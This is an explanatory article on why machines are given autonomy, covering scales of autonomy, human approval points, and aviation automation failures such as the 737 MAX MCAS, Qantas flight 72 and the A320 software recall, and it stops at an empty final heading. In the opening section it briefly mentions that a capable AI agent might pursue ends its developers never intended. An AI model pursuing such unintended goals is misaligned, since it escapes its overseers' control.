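# Why build machines that make their own decisions, and what are the risks?

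## What does it mean for a machine to make its own decisions?

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Simple ones have existed for decades, such as thermostats that switch boilers on and off and autopilots that hold aircraft on course. Newer examples are AI agents, which are programs built around a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code). They can fix bugs in software, shop online or operate a computer for their users. Operator from OpenAI and Devin from Cognition were early products of this kind.

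People hand decisions to machines mostly for ordinary reasons, such as speed, cost and tedium, and sometimes because the machine does the job better. The basic worry is that a machine that acts before anybody has checked its choice can act wrongly, and the damage may come before anybody notices. Some researchers have a more serious concern about AI agents, that a sufficiently capable system might pursue ends its developers never intended. To judge these reasons and risks, one needs a fairly exact idea of what people have allowed a given machine to do. Everyday language doesn't help much, because people use "intelligent", "automatic" and "autonomous" as if they meant the same thing.

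### Sensing, choosing and acting

Machines that act on their own mostly repeat one cycle. The machine takes in information about its surroundings, selects an action, and carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, and the next cycle starts from there. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the air at 18, selects "heat on" over "heat off", and closes a switch. When it later measures 20.5, it opens the switch. The thermostat decides in the limited sense that more than one action was available and its own mechanism determined which one happened.

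An AI agent goes through the same cycle, but each step involves much more. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent reads the error message and the relevant files, chooses a change, edits a file, runs the test again and reads the new result. It continues until the test passes or it reaches some limit. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. It uses a checklist of six properties to tell whether a system is an agent. One is the repeated cycle of perceiving and acting, and the others are a goal, perception, the ability to act, adaptation to feedback and a defined stopping condition.

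A person can enter this cycle at several places, usually between choosing and acting. The machine selects an action, stops at what is called an approval point, and proceeds only if a person agrees. A coding agent can stop before every command, or only before a few kinds, such as deleting files. The approval point can also come earlier, so that a person approves a whole plan before the agent carries it out. This takes less of the person's attention, but they are approving a description of the steps before the agent has chosen most of the details.

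Engineers speak of a human in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens, and a human on the loop when the machine acts unless a person watching it steps in. If the person does nothing, the work stops in the first case but continues in the second, along with any mistakes. Liu and colleagues add a third condition, operation with no real-time oversight, and score the three as low, medium and high risk, respectively.

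Withholding a machine's power to act is not always the cautious choice. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler recounts the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the US accident investigators' preliminary report, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that the car needed emergency braking but could not apply it. Uber's engineers had not let the software brake in emergencies because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. The company had also switched off the manufacturer's own emergency braking so that the two systems would not conflict. The safety driver on board did not prevent the collision.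 The account leaves open whether one second of braking would have saved the pedestrian.

### Capability, automation, autonomy and goals

Four properties of machines are easy to confuse, but a machine can have a lot of one and very little of another. Capability is what a system can do. Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person's approval. A machine has goals of its own if it pursues ends that nobody else supplied.

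An employee may be able to do a job alone and still have to ask before doing it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, applies this distinction to AI agents by rating each system on two five-level scales, one for technical ability and one for permitted autonomy. The ability rating sets the maximum autonomy a system can be given. Within that limit, the organisation decides how much to allow based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anybody could undo it, and who would answer for it. A very able system may therefore work under tight limits while a simpler one works freely in a narrow job. The paper illustrates reversibility with two cases: a person can undo changes that a coding agent saves to a repository (an archive that keeps the earlier versions), but cannot undo control commands that an agent generates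 and executes for an industrial chemical process.

Automation without autonomy is just as common. A pocket calculator does all the arithmetic, but only when somebody presses a key, and it does nothing further with the result. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. This agent is highly autonomous, although it can do very little. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback can do far more but has less autonomy.

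They define autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and the user can be another AI agent. That makes sense for engineers who connect several agents, but it also means that an agent that consults a second agent at every step counts as less autonomous, even though no person has approved anything. For questions about human control, a definition tied to a person's approval seems safer.

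*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents, found no widely accepted definition of the term, and the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by how they work, as language models that direct their own process and use of tools. A definition that fits both is an AI system that pursues a given task over several steps by using tools that act on the world. A tool is any other software the system can operate, such as a web browser or a file editor.

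A person usually gives the machine its task. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions, and Wheeler draws a related distinction between two kinds of autonomy. For Wheeler, systems such as self-driving cars are autonomous in a mild sense, because people have ceded a significant degree of control to them within their domain. A fully autonomous agent would have to form a plan for its own life and revise it in light of experience. He sees a gradient between the two and borrows three measures for it from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far the agent's own history has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from an outside designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Software can in principle have all three to some degree.

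Consciousness becomes relevant only at the far end of that gradient. Wheeler asks whether planning one's own life requires consciousness, or a self to which the plan belongs, and leaves the question open. The mild kind of autonomy requires neither consciousness nor free will. A car that chooses braking over steering, or an agent that chooses one edit over another, has made a decision in the sense that matters for safety and accountability. Wheeler also starts from the intuition that the gravest threats arise only with full autonomy. That is more doubtful, since a system without a life plan might still pursue something harmful because its instructions or training were faulty.

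### Three ways of measuring autonomy

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The study looked at remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where an operator could leave part of the job to a computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later gave the scale the form that most people now cite, which is roughly as follows.

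| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
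| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

The most important step is from level 5, where the machine acts only if a person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects. This changes the person's role from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, but this matters because nobody can step in to correct an action they have not heard about.

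A single number can't describe a whole machine's automation in much detail, so Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A medical scanner might collect and interpret images with little human help while a doctor makes every decision about treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

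Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents is based on what is left for the user to do. They follow one agent, with the same model and tools, through a single research assignment involving the use of generative AI in the United States.

A user acting as an operator plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises on request and offers to complete lines of code. A collaborator plans the work and divides the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any moment. A consultant cannot take over. The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for advice and accepts comments and requests for changes. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as when it needs a database password or confirmation of a report's format. An observer receives a log of the agent's activity and has an emergency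 off-switch.

An approver has less influence over the work than a consultant, although "approver" sounds stricter. The agent makes every choice that it does not class as consequential, and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may find it hard to tell which choices are consequential.

### Four machines on the scales

A thermostat, a phone route planner, an aircraft autopilot and a coding agent show how the scales work together. The user roles only loosely fit the first three, which are not AI agents.

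| Machine | Acquiring and analysing information | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out | Level of ten | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature, compared with a setting | Heat on or off | Machine | 7 or 8 | Observer |
| Route planner | Maps, position, traffic | Recommends a route; the driver chooses | Driver | 3 or 4 | Operator |
| Autopilot | Flight instruments | Control movements that hold the course the pilots set | Machine | About 7 | Observer |
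| Coding agent | Files, error messages, test results | Edits and commands | Machine, with or without approval | 5 to 8, depending on permissions | Any of the five |

The route planner is much more sophisticated than the thermostat. It compares a vast number of paths through a road network and revises its estimate as traffic builds up, while the thermostat compares two numbers. But the thermostat turns on the boiler without anyone's approval, while the route planner cannot steer the car. If it recommends a flooded road, the driver can see the flood and refuse to take it. If the same software is connected to a self-driving car, it controls where the car goes, even though its calculations have not improved.

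The autopilot's row in the table depends on which decision is meant. It has nearly complete authority over the small movements that keep the aircraft level and on course, while the pilots watch, but none over the destination. Most machines that people call autonomous can likewise make some decisions alone but not others, so a useful description of one includes its operating limits, which are the conditions in which it may act alone and the actions it may take. The coding agent has the widest range in the table because its developer or user can change a setting to make it ask before each command or run unattended.

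A high place on any of these scales is also a poor measure of danger by itself. Liu and colleagues score autonomy as one of twelve dimensions of risk, alongside others such as the number of systems an agent can reach, the scale of the harm it could do and whether anyone could reverse its actions. A high score on any one dimension puts a system in the highest risk tier. The scheme is not meant for thermostats, but under this rule a thermostat running unattended would land in the top tier on autonomy alone. Such caution may be right for software with access to a company's records, but the tier does not distinguish a machine that controls one boiler from one that controls a chemical plant.

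## How do autopilots act without human approval, and how do they fail?

An aircraft autopilot, like a thermostat, acts to reduce the difference between a measurement and a setting. The pilots choose the setting, and the autopilot makes every correction without their approval. Some aircraft also have software that takes control without a pilot's request. Both kinds of software rely on instrument readings, and several serious failures began when a computer acted on a false reading.

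### Holding an altitude

Suppose the pilots of an airliner want to stay at 10,000 feet. They enter that figure on a panel and switch on altitude hold, one of the autopilot's modes. A sensor measures the pressure of the outside air, which falls with height, and a computer converts the pressure into an altitude. Say the answer is 9,900 feet. The aircraft is 100 feet too low, so the autopilot has to work out how far to raise the nose. A simplified rule for this is:

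pitch command = K1 × (target height − measured height) − K2 × climb rate

Pitch here means the angle of the nose above or below its position in level flight. Engineers choose the constants K1 and K2 to suit the aircraft. In this example, K1 is 0.02 degrees per foot, and K2 is 0.1 degrees for every foot per second of climb. If the aircraft is flying level, the command is 0.02 × 100 − 0.1 × 0, or 2 degrees nose up.

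The autopilot then compares this 2-degree angle with the pitch its gyroscopes measure, and moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, until the two match. Raising the elevator pushes the tail down and the nose up, so the aircraft starts to climb. The sensor then takes a new reading, and the whole process repeats many times a second.

A few seconds later the aircraft might be at 9,940 feet and climbing at 6 feet per second. The rule now gives 0.02 × 60 − 0.1 × 6, or 0.6 degrees, so the nose is already coming down with 60 feet still to climb. The height term alone would give 1.2 degrees, and the climb-rate term halves that. An aircraft takes time to respond to its elevator, so a rule based on height alone could make it swing repeatedly above and below 10,000 feet. Real autopilots use more elaborate rules and limit the commands. Without a limit, an aircraft 5,000 feet too low would get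 a command to raise its nose by 100 degrees.

The pilots set only the target altitude, 10,000 feet. The autopilot then moves the elevators without anyone's approval, because it adjusts them too often for a person to approve each movement. The pilots are "on the loop", which means they can change the target or disconnect the autopilot at any time.

The rule doesn't test whether the measured height is correct. If the sensor reads 200 feet too low, the autopilot will bring the reading to 10,000 feet and hold the aircraft at 10,200, without making an arithmetic error. Engineers guard against this by fitting several sensors and having the computers compare them. When the readings disagree badly, an autopilot will often disconnect and leave the pilots to fly. This can also be dangerous, as the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 showed.

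### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

Altitude hold does nothing until a pilot switches it on, but many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry software that takes the controls from the pilot for a few seconds if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft, but the pilot has lost track of which way it is heading, is concentrating on a target, or has passed out in a hard turn because the forces drained blood from the brain. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article for the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA.

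The software stores a digital map of the terrain and tracks the aircraft's position, speed and direction. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with the terrain. As long as the predicted path clears the terrain by a set margin, the software does nothing. When the clearance is almost gone, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls the nose up hard, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the software.

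In a hypothetical dive, a jet 3,000 feet above flat ground is losing 600 feet every second and needs 2,100 feet to recover. It has 900 feet to spare, or one and a half seconds, and the software still waits. It waits because fighter pilots dive at the ground and fly low over hills as part of their work. The software can't distinguish a pilot who intends to pull up in one second from one who has fainted until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up.

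The designers settled this conflict by ranking their requirements. The system must first do no harm to the aircraft or its pilot. Second, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Preventing the collision comes third. Avoiding needless activation ranks higher because pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting their attack runs, and because a needless pull-up close to other aircraft could cause an accident.

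Because the system waits, some recoveries will come too late, for instance where the map is wrong. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. That is a developer's estimate of what is possible, and there have been far too few real rescues to confirm it.

Test pilots have also dived at the ground to prove that the system's recovery manoeuvre works. These tests provide less evidence about the rarer and more awkward situations of ordinary service, because a test pilot is awake, well prepared and ready to take over.

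The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of that year, in separate crashes of the type the system was designed to prevent, and that it saved two pilots within four months of its introduction. It later saved a trainee from an allied country by pulling his aircraft up while he was unconscious. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes his meeting with the engineers and test pilots who had proved the system. Popular Science reports that two more pilots passed out over the same Nevada training range about six months apart. In the earlier case, the software engaged at about 2,600 feet.

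The highest published count is in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page that credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents (some F-16s have two seats). The Air Force Research Laboratory's page gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and probably dates from before the latest rescue. Both organisations helped to build the system and have an interest in a high number. Still, these rescues are easier to believe than most claims about accidents that didn't happen, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has very few other ways to survive.

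### An emergency landing that nobody requested

Auto GCAS holds the controls for seconds, while Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, can take over the rest of a flight. It is intended for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, perhaps because of a heart attack or lack of oxygen. Once engaged, it chooses an airport and runway, a decision that an ordinary autopilot leaves entirely to the pilots. It then informs air traffic control in a synthetic voice, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop.

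A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, but it can also start automatically. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, a related Garmin function begins an emergency descent when cabin pressure becomes abnormally low, because people at high altitude quickly lose consciousness without extra oxygen. If the descent goes on long enough, Autoland engages. The equipment cannot directly measure whether the pilots are conscious, so it relies on conditions in which they may well be unconscious.

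Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 from Buffalo River Aviation's fleet. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft was flying from Aspen, Colorado, to another base with two pilots and no passengers. It was built in 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland only in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

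Soon after take-off, the crew reported a cabin pressure problem to air traffic control. According to FLYING, Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsend, said that Autoland engaged by itself after cabin pressure dropped beyond safe levels. Both pilots were conscious. The heise online article *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system in control. Autoland landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and nobody was hurt.

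In one respect the system made a mistake, because it is meant for pilots who can't fly and these two could. They ended up supervising a landing that neither had ordered. The mistake did no damage, since they could have disconnected the system and taken over. It would be hard to design an automatic trigger that activated for every unconscious pilot and never for a conscious one.

The landing succeeded, but it was only one landing, with two able pilots on board in case it went badly. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes Garmin confirming that this was the system's first use outside tests and demonstrations. When that article appeared, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still gathering information to decide whether to investigate, so the account of what happened in the cockpit comes mainly from the operator.

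### The Boeing 737 MAX

Switching off an airliner's autopilot does not switch off its other automatic functions. One such function on the Boeing 737 MAX worked only while the pilots were flying by hand. It caused two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose rise more readily than regulators allow. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It used the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the measured angle was high, the wing flaps were up and the autopilot was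 off.

The MAX has two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Boeing's engineers had also made MCAS more powerful during development. An early version could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time, while the final version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees over roughly ten seconds.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and mechanics had fitted it the day before. Once the flaps were up, MCAS responded to a stall that did not exist and pushed the nose down. The captain stopped and reversed the movement by pressing the trim switches on his control column. But the sensor still showed a high angle, so MCAS began again about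 five seconds after he released the switches.

This happened more than 20 times. The captain kept undoing the movements until he handed the controls to his first officer, whose corrections were too short to cancel them. The nose dropped and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

The pilots could stop it with two switches between their seats, which cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. They could then turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The crew who flew the same aircraft the previous evening, with the same faulty sensor, had used these switches and reached Jakarta. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither crew knew about it. Flight 610's pilots also faced a false stall warning and disagreeing readings of speed and height, all caused by the one sensor. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an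 unwanted stabiliser movement and deal with it promptly, and had not examined how they would cope with the other problems the same fault would cause.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the switches after the first crash, but knowing about them was not enough to prevent a second. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left sensor jumped to a reading of about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators shows that the crew cut the power to the stabiliser, then tried to move it with the hand-turned wheel and could not. The aircraft was flying very fast by then, and at such speeds the force of the air on the tail makes the wheel extremely hard to turn. Flight data show electric trim commands shortly before the end, which would have been possible only with the power back on. MCAS then pushed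 the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide that month. In November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared it to fly again with new software. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle becomes high, and the pilots can always overcome that movement by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training that covers MCAS.

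Comparing the sensors would have kept MCAS from acting on either of the flights that crashed. If a false reading still gets through, the other software changes let MCAS push the nose down only once and by a limited amount, which pilots can correct without first working out the cause.

### Qantas flight 72

Comparing several sensors is therefore a sensible precaution, but its effectiveness depends on how the software compares them. The Airbus A330 operating Qantas flight 72 had three independent units supplying angle-of-attack data, and two of them worked correctly throughout. The plane still dived suddenly on 7 October 2008 while cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth.

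The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the fault to one of the three units, which began to send brief false values, or spikes. Many occurred because the unit's processor put the label of one measurement on the value of another, so an altitude, for example, could be sent as an angle. The unit marked the false values as valid, and no fault message warned the crew to distrust its air data.

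In normal flight, the A330's flight-control computers compared the three angles and used the average of the first two. If either of those two strayed far from the others, the computers used a stored value instead of the current readings for 1.2 seconds, long enough for a single spike to pass. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers could accept the false angle as genuine.

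About two minutes after the spikes began, the computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The aircraft lost 650 feet, then another 400 feet in a milder dive less than three minutes later.

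The crew could have done very little about the first dive. The autopilot had already disconnected, so they could not use the usual remedy of turning it off, and the faulty command ended before anyone could have diagnosed it. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* describes the disconnection as the first sign that something was wrong. A stream of warnings followed, most of them false. The faulty unit would keep producing spikes until someone shut it down, but the crew had no procedure for recognising this failure. The captain diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate.

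Passengers had more control than the pilots over one thing that affected injuries, which was whether they wore their seat belts. At least 60 were seated with their belts undone, and injuries were far more frequent and severe among people who were unbelted or standing.

Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned how the computers handle the angle of attack, so that spikes with this spacing could no longer cause a dive. The maker of the data unit promised to improve its self-testing. It could do little more, because nobody found out what had set off the spikes. The fault had appeared only three times in over 128 million hours of use, two of them in the same unit.

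Airbus's engineers reviewed the original software, analysed its safety and tested it in simulators in the early 1990s without noticing the gap. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, then flew for over 28 million hours, and this was the only known case where the gap affected a flight. The design was very safe by most standards, but a flaw can stay hidden for a long time if only a rare coincidence exposes it.

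### The A320 recall of 2025

In the Boeing and Qantas cases, the computer acted on a wrong number that came from outside it. On 30 October 2025, the error probably arose within the computer itself. JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators.

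The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. These figures come from the NTSB's record of the event, which the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

On an A320, commands from the pilots and the autopilot go to elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which work out how far to move each tail surface. The elevator can therefore move differently from what the autopilot commanded, even when the autopilot is working correctly. According to the BEA notice, the dive probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another.

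Airbus concluded that radiation had corrupted the data. A fast particle that passes through a chip can change a single stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a single-event upset, or a bit flip. If the changed digit is part of a number that controls the elevator, the computer may move the elevator when nobody commanded it to.

Avionics designers have known about bit flips for decades. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Three separate channels can make the same calculation and vote on the result, so that two correct channels outvote a corrupted one. Software can also protect its own data. In the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, Daniels, a safety engineer, and his colleagues stored every critical value three times, with one copy inverted. If a particle altered one copy, the software could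 detect the difference and restore the value from the other two.

The fault on the A320 appeared soon after a software update. In *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, Airbus traced the weakness to one version of the software, L104, running on one type of ELAC. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not affected. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function whose results the other channels did not check, and that the software lacked enough protection of its own. He says this is a guess. Because the vulnerable version ran into trouble so quickly, he also infers that bit flips are probably quite common at cruising altitude and that most aircraft software copes with them unnoticed.

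The type of particle is less certain than the headlines suggested. Airbus (2025) told the public on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt the data. But SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, says that no solar particle storm was in progress on 30 October and that a cosmic ray from elsewhere in space is more likely. It also says Airbus inferred radiation by elimination, after tests on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts ruled out the other explanations Airbus examined. That inference is reasonable, but it is less direct evidence than finding the altered digit would be.

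The Australian investigators, the ATSB, found too little evidence to tell whether a particle strike occurred on Qantas flight 72, and they called such strikes a continuing risk for aircraft equipment. The Belgian article wrongly says they thought a strike extremely unlikely. The two incidents may have more in common than the comparison suggests.

JetBlue's pilots had no time to prevent the dive, which the autopilot corrected within seconds. The concern was that a larger movement could happen on another flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), an order from the European Union's aviation regulator, describes the worst case as an elevator movement that could strain the aircraft beyond its structural limits. Even a skilled crew could not recover from that.

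The repair was to go back to the previous version of the software, L103+. Airbus told airlines to do this before each aircraft's next flight and estimated that it would take three hours of labour. On some aircraft, mechanics could load the old software into the existing computers, but on others they had to replace both units. The European regulator made the instruction compulsory but allowed short flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The American regulator issued a matching order, which it later published as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

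The alert potentially applied to around 6,000 aircraft. By 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 of them still needed the change (Airbus, 2025). Airlines cancelled and delayed flights over the weekend to make the change, but they did not have to wait until the cause was settled. The NTSB's investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. The European order of July 2026 keeps the ban on L104 and allows airlines to fit later versions that Airbus has approved.

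## When is it better to let the machine decide?

When a machine must ask a person before acting, it has to wait, the person has to give the request attention, and the person sometimes makes a worse choice than the machine would have. It is better to let the machine decide when these drawbacks outweigh the harm from the extra mistakes it makes alone. One can sometimes roughly estimate both, and small changes in the situation can reverse the answer.

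### Why a person may be unable to help

In the short personal essay *Why Autonomous Software?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gives five reasons to let software decide: speed, places people can't reach, complexity, human bias, and the need for decisions to continue whatever happens.

The benefit of a faster decision is the easiest to calculate. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 45 metres during a human reaction time of 1.5 seconds, before the brakes engage. If the brakes then slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 56 metres to stop, or 101 in all. Software that reacted in 0.2 seconds would stop it in 62 metres. If a lorry is standing 80 metres ahead, the software stops the car 18 metres short of it, while a human driver hits it at about 66 km/h. Asking the driver for permission to brake would be slower still, because the driver's reaction time would be added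 to the software's.

Navies face the same problem with incoming attacks. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on sharing control between people and computers, describes three settings of the Aegis combat system for warships. In the first, an operator controls everything. In the second, the system handles the preparation and the operator only presses the fire button. In the third, the system defends the ship without an operator, because there may be no time to press the button.

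Distance can make it impractical for a machine to ask a person what to do, even when nothing is urgent. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover that needed approval for a turn would wait about 6 to 44 minutes for the reply. A robot searching a collapsed building may have no connection at all.

A person can also be present and in contact but too busy. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, pointed out that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied full thrust and climbed at once, but forgot they had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, and the plane hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the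 crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

Sometimes the machine has better information than the person. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Their collision-avoidance equipment had coordinated instructions for one to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller who did not know this told the crew that was meant to climb to descend instead. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) attributes the collision to a pilot's decision to follow the controller instead of the equipment. The equipment only advises, partly because it occasionally recommends needless manoeuvres, and pilots may disregard it when they are sure it is wrong.

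Complexity is a weaker reason to let a machine decide than it appears. If a person cannot follow the machine's reasoning, their approval adds little protection, but they also cannot tell whether the machine can be trusted to decide alone. Sawtell-Rickson considers complexity the only reason that really calls for autonomy, since in the other cases the software may just be following a program. That view of autonomy seems too narrow, because a car that brakes by a fixed rule still brakes without anyone's approval.

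The argument from human bias is also uncertain. The essay's example is nuclear retaliation, which a machine would carry out without delay but a person might refuse to. Many people would consider refusal the better decision.

### What 600 approvals cost

Many of the decisions people hand to machines are easy and can wait, but there are a lot of them. Suppose a coding agent needs 600 actions to finish a job and each takes 2 seconds. Working alone, it finishes in 20 minutes. If every action also waits 30 seconds for approval, the job takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, sixteen times as long.

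Buying a faster agent would hardly help, for a reason computer designers have understood since the 1960s. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl examined whether computers could be sped up by having many processors share the work. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, which seemed to have to be done one step at a time. He thought designers might halve that share but not cut it to a third of its size. Extra processors could speed up only the rest, so he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a single processor, however many were used.

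Engineers now call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share P of the original time becomes S times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P / S)

As S grows, P / S approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − P). The lecture notes *Moore's Law* give this limit for the case of many processors. In the job with approvals, the agent works for 2 of every 32 seconds, so P is 0.0625. Making the agent ten times faster gives a speed-up of only 1.06, and the job still takes 5 hours and 2 minutes. Even if the agent acted instantly, the job would take 5 hours, all spent waiting for a person.

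Cutting the number of approvals works far better. If only one action in 20 needs approval, the waiting falls to 15 minutes and the whole job takes 35 minutes.

Computer designers partly got around Amdahl's limit by giving large machines larger problems, in which the part that must be done one step at a time often grows slowly. This doesn't work when a person must approve each action, because a job with twice as many actions needs twice as many approvals, so the person's share of the time never shrinks.

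How the person spends the 30 seconds also matters. If they spend 5 of them reading and the other 25 doing something else, they could serve about six agents in turn. If they need all 30 to understand the request, one agent keeps them busy for nearly the whole five hours.

Whether those hours are worth it depends on what could go wrong. If the person's time costs $40 an hour, 600 approvals cost $200. If the unsupervised agent has a 1% chance of doing $5,000 of damage, the expected damage is $50, and even perfect checking would cost four times what it saved. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting records worth $1 million, the expected damage is $1,000 and checking is well worth $200, at least if the person notices the bad request. Asking for approval only before deletions would cost less and might prevent nearly all of that loss.

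Inagaki and two colleagues modelled the same choice for emergencies by simulating operators and automation dealing with a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. They compared three levels from Sheridan and Verplank's scale: acting after approval (level 5), acting unless vetoed in time (level 6), and acting and then informing the operator (level 7). Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator, so asking for approval was best on neither measure. These results depend on how reliable the modellers assumed people and machines to be.

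### Comparing the mistakes of people and machines

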